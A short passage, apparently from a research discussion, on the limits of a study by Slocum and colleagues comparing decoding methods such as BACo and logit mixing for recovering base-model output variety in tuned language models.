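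This limit applies to decoding from the tuned model alone. BACo and logit mixing also use the base or reference model's probabilities, and Slocum and colleagues did not test either. Their comparison on chat prompts started from an instruct model, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods would match the variety of an untuned base model at higher quality.
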